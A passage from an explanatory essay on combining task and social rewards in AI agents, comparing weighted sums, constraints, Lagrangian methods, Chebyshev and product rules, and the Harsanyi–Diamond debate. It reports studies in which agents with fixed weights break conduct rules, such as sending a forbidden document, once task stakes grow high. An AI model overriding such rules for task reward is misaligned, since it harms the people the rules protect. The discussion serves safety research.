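- All copies face the same situation, and the same action earns the reward for all of them.
- Situations and rewards are independent from one generation to the next, with fixed probabilities.
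- The population is so large that the share of copies taking each action exactly equals its probability.

The fastest-growing population then takes each action exactly as often as people reward it. If people never reward sending the document, the population never sends it. The fixed linear policy can't do this, because its probabilities are never exactly zero.

In the numerical example, both stakes, u_T and u_C, range from 0.25 to 3. When u_C is below 2, people reward the task action more than half the time if u_T is larger than u_C. When u_C is 2 or more, they never reward it. The weights that lose the least growth are θ_T = 2.18 and θ_C = 2.98, so λ is about 1.37. With these weights, the policy takes the task action 64% of the time when u_T = 3 and u_C = 2, although people never reward it in that case.

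The claim that a large enough task reward can lead the agent to harm others needs far weaker assumptions than the model of growth. It holds for any agent that uses the same two weights in every situation, as long as the task weight is positive, the task stakes can rise without limit, and the probability of choosing an action rises from 0 to 1 as its score advantage grows. Brennan and colleagues add that other scalar objectives need not have this weakness, and that their agent can't ask for clarification or defer to a person.

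A defender of the weighted sum can reply that a large enough benefit should outweigh a harm, if the agent scores both correctly. Suppose the document is an unconscious patient's medical record, and a doctor at another hospital needs it within the hour but isn't on the list of permitted recipients. An agent that never breaks the rule would let the patient die. The building study by Chen and colleagues shows the drawback of inflexibility in a milder case. When they re-scored their results with comfort worth a hundredth as much, the controller with w = 1,000 did 28% better than the one that treated comfort as a strict requirement.

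The numerical example shows why the scores matter. To make the agent usually refuse in every forbidden situation, λ has to be above 3/2 = 1.5. But any such λ also makes the agent usually refuse when u_T = 1.2 and u_C = 1, where people reward the task action 60% of the time. The designer could avoid this by keeping λ = 1 and scoring conduct stakes of 2 or more as 100. The agent would then usually break the rule only if the task stakes exceeded 100, and in this example they never exceed 3.

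So the dispute is partly about why people never reward the forbidden action. They may think the harm is very large, in which case a better score solves the problem. Or they may think no benefit to the task could justify it, in which case every finite score is too low for some possible task. We can't tell which is true by observing what people reward when the task stakes are at most 3.

In the model, the agent observes the task stakes directly, but a real assistant often learns how urgent a request is from the person making it, who can exaggerate. If the agent uses a fixed weight, dishonest people have a reason to exaggerate until it agrees. This is an argument for firm rules even if a large enough task reward could justify any harm, because the designer may be more confident in the rule than in the agent's estimate of the stakes.

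### What a designer can check

λ doesn't determine how much harm the agent does, so a designer who reports it should also report the resulting task and social returns, the units of both, and the return of each affected person or group. The Craft World results of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues are a good model because they give both agents' returns for each range of weights.

Threshold weights show how much an error in λ would matter. In the simultaneous version of Craft World, where the thresholds are 1/90 and 1, an agent with λ = 0.1 would behave the same even if the designer had overstated or understated the second agent's rewards by a factor of 8. But an agent with λ = 0.95 would switch policies if the designer had overstated those rewards by 6%.

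If the agent can find the exact maximum, the designer can locate the thresholds without trying hundreds of weights:

1. Find the best policy at λ = 0 and at a very high λ.
2. Calculate the weight at which these two policies tie, and find the best policy at that weight.
3. If a new policy scores higher than both, repeat step 2 for the new policy and each of its neighbours. If none does, the tie is a real threshold.

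For the original delivery robot, this procedure finds the middle route at λ = 1, where the short and long routes tie, and then confirms the thresholds of 3/7 and 7/3. This takes five searches for three routes, and in general about two searches for each policy that is optimal at some weight. Trained agents only approximate the maximum, so the designer should repeat runs near each threshold.

These thresholds apply only to the environment in which the designer found them, so the weight also needs testing in others. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest varying the simulated environment, as engineers do when they test safety-critical software, but warn that this isn't foolproof. A few tests may not be enough. In the building study, the weight of 10,000 did more than 1% worse than the strict requirement in 6 of the 48 new buildings, so a designer who tested it in five of the 48 at random would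 have had about an even chance of missing all six.

Some tests should use higher stakes than the agent met in training. Brennan and colleagues recommend holding the conduct stakes fixed, raising the task stakes and recording how often the agent breaks the rule. They tested small neural networks trained on rewards for their own actions. In situations where people never rewarded breaking the rule, the networks always followed it at task stakes up to the highest used in training. At twice the highest training stakes, they broke it 69% or 83% of the time, depending on whether training had reused earlier experience.

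## Constraints, worst-case objectives and strict priorities

No fixed λ makes the delivery robot take the route worth (4, 4), but several other rules do. These rules differ in which outcomes they can reach, what the designer has to choose, and how hard they are to learn.

| Rule | What the agent does | What the designer sets |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Maximises T + λS | The price of a unit of social return |
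| Constraint | Maximises T among policies with S ≥ c | The lowest acceptable social return |
| Chebyshev | Minimises the larger of two weighted shortfalls from an ideal point | How the two shortfalls should compare |
| Thresholded priority | Raises S as far as c, then maximises T | The level at which S stops having priority |
| Product | Maximises √(T × S) | The zero point of each return |

### A floor under the social return

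Under a constraint, the agent maximises its task return while keeping its social return at or above c. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) describes the usual model, a constrained Markov decision process, which adds limits on long-run costs to an ordinary Markov decision process. With c = 4, the short route violates the constraint, and the robot prefers the middle route to the long one because the middle route's task return is 4 and the long route's is 0.

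This works for every Pareto-optimal outcome, whatever the shape of the achievable set. Suppose the designer wants a Pareto-optimal outcome (t, s) and sets c = s. Every allowed policy then has social return of at least s, so one with task return above t would dominate (t, s), which is impossible. For the same reason, an allowed policy with task return t can't have social return above s. So every optimal policy under the constraint achieves exactly (t, s).

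Constraints can also reach points inside a flat edge. In the two-state example, reaching the outcome (10, 4.5) with a single weight required λ to be exactly 1 and ties to happen to break in favour of that outcome. With c = 4.5, an agent that is allowed to randomise reaches the same outcome, and a small error in c shifts the outcome only slightly along the edge.

A floor guarantees a minimum social return however much task reward the agent must give up to meet it, and that can be a lot. If the designer raises c from 4 to 4.1, the robot switches to the long route and the delivery earns nothing. At c = 11, no route meets the floor. The agent also gets no credit for exceeding c, so at c = 0 a route worth (10, 0) ties with one worth (10, 4).

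The floor applies to the average over runs, so a robot that may randomise can meet c = 4 by taking the short route 60% of the time and the long one 40%, for an average of (6, 4). This beats the middle route on average, but the children have to scatter on most days. A designer who objects to this needs a limit on each run. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that many researchers who want to limit the harm in a language model's outputs settle for a looser limit on expected harm, because it is easier to train with.

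### Finding λ automatically

The standard way to solve a constrained problem brings λ back. Define the Lagrangian as

T + λ(S − c)

For a fixed λ, the term −λc is the same for every policy, so the agent maximises the ordinary weighted sum. Here, though, the algorithm adjusts λ, now called a Lagrange multiplier, raising it while S is below c and lowering it while S is above c, but never below zero. If the agent would meet the floor anyway, λ ends at zero, as *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) points out for floors on several rewards at once.

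To see where λ settles, let g(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies. It is never below the best constrained task return, because the best constrained policy has S ≥ c and so scores at least its own task return. The algorithm looks for the λ that makes g as small as possible. In the two-state example with c = 4.5, the three corners of the frontier give

g(λ) = the largest of 12.5 − 2.5λ, 6.5 + 3.5λ and 4 + 4λ

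The minimum is 10, at λ = 1, and 10 is also the best task return possible while meeting the floor. The two numbers always agree if the achievable set is convex and some policy strictly exceeds the floor. In that case, raising c by a small amount lowers the best task return by λ times that amount. The corners (12.5, 2) and (6.5, 8) still tie at λ = 1, so the agent has to mix them in the proportions 7 to 5.

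Now take the three delivery routes, without randomising, and c = 4:

g(λ) = the largest of 10 − 4λ, 4 and 6λ

The minimum is 6, again at λ = 1, but the best route that meets the floor earns only 4. The difference of 2 is the duality gap. At λ = 1 the short and long routes both beat the middle one. If the robot takes the short route, λ rises and the robot soon switches to the long route. Then λ falls and the robot switches back. It never takes the middle route, which is the solution to the constrained problem. The robot could earn 6 by mixing the short and long routes, which we ruled out.

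Neural networks have the same problem when the frontier bends inwards. Degrave and Korshunova tried several training methods on their two small models. When they calculated λ in advance and kept it fixed, the model with the outward-bulging frontier met its limit, but some runs of the model with the inward-bending frontier did not. When they adjusted λ during training, the second model kept moving back and forth along the frontier. λ grows for as long as the model breaks the limit, so it is still large when the model first meets the limit, and it pushes the model further than the limit requires. Agnihotri's thesis also lists oscillation and weak enforcement among the common faults of Lagrangian methods.

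Degrave and Korshunova recommend a fix from a 1988 paper by Platt and Barr, which damps the oscillation and settled on both kinds of frontier. In our notation, each training step then follows the gradient of

T + λ(S − c) − (d/2)(S − c)²

where d is the strength of the damping. With λ = 1, d = 0.5 and c = 4, the short, middle and long routes score 2, 4 and −3, so the middle route wins. The squared term makes this possible, because the score is no longer a weighted sum. It is zero when S = c, so d affects how quickly training settles but not where.

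### Constraints on language models

If a language model can produce any distribution over responses, its achievable set is convex, so the multiplier λ works in principle. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses this to reduce the problem to a search for λ. With a limit on expected harm and a penalty for deviating from the reference model, the best policy for each λ has a known formula.

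In the earlier example with three responses and β = 4, suppose the developer requires an average social reward of 5. The search ends at λ ≈ 1.05, where the averages are (4.5, 5.0). Even so, 36% of the time the model gives the response whose social reward is 0.

In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to 7-billion-parameter models. They argue that users rarely know their weights, and ask what a preference of 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety would mean. Their method, MOPO, uses comparisons between pairs of responses. It maximises the probability that a judge prefers the model's response to a baseline response on the main objective, and requires that probability to be at least b on each secondary objective. Each secondary objective has a multiplier that rises whenever the model falls short of this floor. Because the probabilities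 come from limited data, MOPO applies the floor to a cautious estimate of each one.

The practical version loses some of the clarity of a fixed floor because its floor moves. Nobody knows suitable values of b beforehand, so the algorithm regularly resets b to a fraction β of what a recent version of the model achieved. If β = 0.9, ten resets could in principle lower the floor to about 35% of its starting level.

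On the Zephyr-7b-beta model, MOPO reached normalised scores of 0.53 for helpfulness and 0.51 for harmlessness, compared with 0.35 and 0.33 for a method that trains on a weighted combination. On a Mistral model, a method that takes the desired weights as an input did slightly better than MOPO on helpfulness and equally well on harmlessness. These results are poor evidence that weighted sums can't reach good trade-offs. If a policy maximised a weighted sum, no other policy with the same freedom to move away from the reference model could score higher on both rewards. MOPO has more freedom because it periodically replaces the reference model with a recent version of its own policy, and it may also train better.

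In another test, Agnihotri and colleagues set lower and upper limits on response length. The average length stayed within the limits each time, but individual responses could again fall outside them.

### Minimising the worst shortfall

Chebyshev scalarisation starts from an ideal point (T*, S*) that is at least as good as every achievable outcome on both returns. The agent minimises

the larger of w(T* − T) and (1 − w)(S* − S)

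For the delivery robot, the ideal point is (10, 10). At w = 0.5, the short and long routes each have a worst weighted shortfall of 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the middle route has 0.5 × 6 = 3, so the robot takes the middle route. It makes the same choice for every w between 0.375 and 0.625.

On a graph of the two returns, outcomes with equal scores form a right-angled corner instead of a straight line, and a corner can reach into a dent in the frontier. A designer can select any Pareto-optimal outcome P by placing the ideal point strictly above every achievable outcome and making each weight inversely proportional to P's shortfall on that return. P's two weighted shortfalls are then equal. Any outcome that scores as well must have shortfalls no larger than P's on both returns, so it must match P, because no outcome dominates P. Qiu and colleagues prove that, as the weights vary, the minimisers cover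 all Pareto-optimal policies, whether or not the agent may randomise. Some minimisers may be only weakly Pareto-optimal.

The weight now controls the relative size of the two shortfalls from the ideal point. In the two-state example the ideal point is (12.5, 8.5), and at w = 0.5 an agent that may randomise chooses (9.25, 5.25), which is 3.25 short on each return. This point is in the middle of a flat edge, so no λ makes it the only optimum. But the setting of w depends on the units of both returns and on the ideal point, which the designer may not know.

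The main drawback is that learning becomes harder. Ordinary value updates work because the score of a whole run equals the reward now plus the score of the rest, which no longer holds when the score is a maximum. Suppose a robot has collected (6, 1) on the first leg of a trip and can add either (3, 3) or (0, 8) on the second. Measured against the ideal (10, 10) with equal weights, the two options alone have worst shortfalls of 7 and 10, so the first looks better. But the totals for the whole trip are (9, 4) and (6, 9), with worst shortfalls of 6 and 4, so the second is better.

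Van Moffaert and colleagues made this kind of stepwise comparison. Their learner kept a separate value estimate for each objective and applied the Chebyshev formula to the estimates in the current state. They state that it converges if the agent tries every action often enough, but the usual proof requires scores that add up. The method still helped find varied policies. Over 50 trials, it raised the average hypervolume from 762 to 938 in Deep Sea Treasure and by 46% in a car-driving task with three objectives. It is less satisfactory for controlling the trade-off, since the policy learned at a given w may not be the best one for that w.

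There are two sounder approaches. If each run matters, the agent can remember the rewards it has collected. In *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*, Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict the whole distribution of future returns for each action. The agent adds the rewards so far to each possible future return, scores each total and averages the scores. Storing a joint distribution over several objectives takes much more memory than storing one number.

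If outcomes are judged by their averages and the agent may randomise, Qiu and colleagues rewrite the larger shortfall as the maximum weighted average of the two shortfalls over all possible weights. Their algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current weights and shifting weight to the objective with the larger shortfall. The method therefore still uses a weighted sum, but the algorithm finds the weights.

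### Strict priority and low-impact agents

Under strict priority for others, the agent maximises social return and uses task return only to break ties, so the delivery robot takes the long route. Strict priority for the task gives the short route. With finitely many outcomes, a large enough or small enough λ produces the same choices, so strict priority adds little to the outcomes a weight can reach.

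Under thresholded priority, the agent first maximises the smaller of S and c, then maximises T among the policies that tie. At c = 4, the middle and long routes tie in the first step, and the robot takes the middle route because it has the higher T. This method gives the same answer as requiring S to be at least c, whenever some policy can meet that floor. When none can, as at c = 11, it still selects a route, in this case the long one, which comes closest to the floor.

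*Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2021) builds agents on this pattern, with one reward for the task and another for leaving the environment undisturbed. The second reward is potential-based, meaning it equals the change in a number assigned to each state, such as minus the distance from the starting state. Without discounting, these changes add up to the difference between the last state's number and the first's, so an agent that moves a chair out of its way and puts it back receives no net penalty. Like other penalties for change, though, this one doesn't distinguish harmful changes from welcome ones.

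They compared several priority rules with an ordinary learner in gridworlds, and scored every agent with a separate function for the behaviour they wanted. The experiments showed that noisy estimates cause problems for priority rules. Suppose two actions are both harmless, with task returns of 10 and 2, and the threshold rules out any harm. If the agent wrongly estimates the social return of the first action at −0.01, it takes the second and loses 8 units of task return. In a weighted sum with λ = 1, the same error would lower the first action's score by only 0.01, and the agent would still choose it. Learned values always contain some error, so this weakness also matters outside gridworlds.

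Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, replaced the threshold with a smooth curve. They pass each objective's value x through

ln(x + 1) if x is positive, and 1 − exp(−x) otherwise

and add the results. A social value of −1 becomes −1.7, and a task value above 4.6 can outweigh it. At −2 the task value has to exceed 594, and at −3 it has to exceed 190 million. The agent still has a price, but the price rises so steeply that serious harm is out of reach in most tasks.

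In one of their tests, taken from the 2021 study by Vamplew and co-authors, an agent carries bottles along a corridor. It can hold two at a time, but then it sometimes drops one, which breaks. Over 100 repetitions of 5,000 rounds each, the agent learned faster with the curve than with thresholded priority. The curve also means the designer no longer has to pick a threshold, but it depends heavily on units. Doubling every number turns a harm of −1, which a modest gain can outweigh, into a harm of −2.

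### Rewarding balance with a product

Economists often describe a preference for balance with a concave welfare function, in which each extra unit counts for less as a party becomes better off. The product form √(T × S) is one example. It scores the short and long routes 0 and the middle route 4, without requiring a choice of weight. For small changes it acts like a weighted sum with λ = T/S, so an agent at (8, 2) will give up as many as 4 units of task return per unit of social return, while an agent at (4, 4) will give up only 1.

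An advantage of the product over λ is that the choice of units doesn't matter, because multiplying all social returns by 10 multiplies every score by the same factor. But the choice of zero points can change the ranking. If we add 10 to both returns of every route, the scores become 14.1, 14 and 14.1, and the middle route loses.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTALIGN*, trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on √(U × L), where U is the user's welfare and L is the model's. Half of U comes from scores for answer quality, and the rest from scores for brevity and speed. L is 40% answer quality, 20% brevity and 40% use of a prescribed game-theoretic reasoning format. L therefore mostly measures the form of the response, and its trade-off with U is milder than a conflict between two people. Each response gets a single score, so the product is an ordinary reward and causes no difficulty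 for learning.

They compared the product with an equal-weight linear combination on four sets of questions:

| Test | Linear: U, L | Product: U, L | √(U × L) score, linear → product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.292, 0.626 | 0.417, 0.611 | 0.426 → 0.500 |
| Writing | 0.397, 0.780 | 0.465, 0.753 | 0.554 → 0.590 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.618, 0.798 | 0.656, 0.816 | 0.701 → 0.731 |
| Safety | 0.620, 0.804 | 0.622, 0.824 | 0.682 → 0.714 |

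In the last column, the product model scores about 7% higher on average, but that column uses the same formula it was trained on. On all four tests, the product model also has a higher U + L than the linear model, which was trained to maximise U + L. The linear model had therefore not found the best policy for its own objective. The experiment shows that the product was easier to train on in this setting, but gives little evidence about which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach. In a separate study, people rated the product model's answers 11% higher than those of a model that had only imitated good examples, but Zhu and colleagues didn't include the linear model.

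### Harsanyi's case for adding up

The best-known argument for a weighted sum comes from the economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It concerns how a group should rank lotteries, meaning options with uncertain outcomes, and has three premises:

1. Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility.
2. The group's ranking also follows expected utility. In particular, if two options are equally good, replacing one with the other inside a lottery makes no difference.
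3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

These premises imply that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant. By the third premise, the group's utility depends only on the list of everyone's expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities from the two, by the first premise, and the same is true of the group, by the second. A biased coin gives a weighted average instead, and the only functions that preserve all such averages are weighted sums plus a constant. If the group also prefers one lottery to another whenever someone prefers it and nobody has the opposite preference, the weights can all be positive.

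Any rule that rewards balance has to break a premise. Suppose Ann and Ben can either get 5 units of utility each for sure or toss a coin that gives one of them 10 and the other 0. Each expects 5 either way and is indifferent. If the group multiplies their utilities in each outcome and then averages, the toss scores 0 and the sure option 25, which violates the third premise. If it averages each person's utility first and then multiplies, both options score 25. But the toss then scores higher than either of its possible outcomes, which score 0 each, and this violates the second premise.

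The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so it leaves open how to compare one person's utility with another's. It also applies only to utilities that already reflect each person's attitude to risk. Amartya Sen and others have objected that such utilities describe how people choose between lotteries and may not measure how well off they are. A robot's task reward may not even be anyone's utility, and Harsanyi's argument supports T + λS only if T and S stand for the utilities of the people involved.

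### Diamond's coin toss

Peter Diamond (1967), in a comment on Harsanyi's paper, objected to the second premise. Suppose somebody has a benefit that can't be divided, and Ann and Ben deserve it equally. They can give it to Ann or toss a coin to decide who gets it. If the two outcomes are equally good, the second premise implies that tossing the coin is exactly as good as giving the benefit to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Ben a fair chance.

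Suppose a robot has to disturb either Ann or Ben every day. If each would lose the same amount, an equal-weight sum gives the same score to tossing a coin and to always disturbing Ben. If Ann would lose slightly more than Ben, always disturbing Ben scores strictly higher.

One reply is that the outcomes are badly described. Losing a fair toss is different from never having had a chance, and if the utilities include that difference, the toss will have the higher weighted sum. The philosopher John Broome has examined this reply and its danger. If we may redescribe outcomes whenever a premise gives the wrong answer, the premise no longer rules anything out. The designer would also have to assign a number to unfairness.

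Another reply is that Diamond's preference is unstable. After the coin lands in Ann's favour, giving her the benefit outright still looks worse than tossing a coin, so the same reasoning seems to call for another toss. Mark Machina answered in 1989 that Ben has already had his chance, and that past events can affect what is fair now. This restores consistency, but an artificial agent would need a record of past tosses in its state.

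Harsanyi held that social decisions are not exempt from the standards of rational choice. That seems right about the instability, but less convincing as an answer to Ben. Diamond's case is strongest when an agent deals with the same people repeatedly, because a tiny difference in returns would otherwise put every burden on one person.

### One reward or several

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues argue, as Vamplew and co-authors did in 2018, that a single utility may leave something out, and that such an omission matters more the more freedom the agent has. They conclude that designers should give agents separate measures for safety and other human concerns alongside the task reward, and combine them using rules such as thresholds.

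The best-known statement of the opposing view is *Reward is Enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton. It proposes that maximising one scalar reward is enough to produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence, including social ones. Vamplew and co-authors replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that even if this approach produced intelligence, it would carry an unacceptable risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

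When the outcome of each run matters, a single scalar reward can express any rule for scoring a run from its totals, such as the product or the Chebyshev formula. The designer includes the running totals in the agent's state, gives no reward until the end of the run, and then gives the score as the reward. This reward comes late and is hard to learn from.

The answer fails for rules about averages because no scalar reward can make a coin toss strictly better than both of its options, as we saw with the minimum of Ann's and Ben's expected returns. A scalar reward therefore cannot express Diamond's preference for a fair chance unless the outcome itself records how the agent made the choice. A floor on average social return has the same problem when the best policy must randomise, because a scalar reward can make the required mixture one of several tied optima but not the only one.

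A separate reward for side effects protects people only if somebody has thought to measure the side effect, and a designer who has measured it could also add it to a single reward. But separate rewards let an operator keep a record of each return, see the agent's estimate of the harm it will do, and change the rule for combining the returns. With a single combined reward, the same total could come from a modest task done harmlessly or a valuable one that harmed someone.
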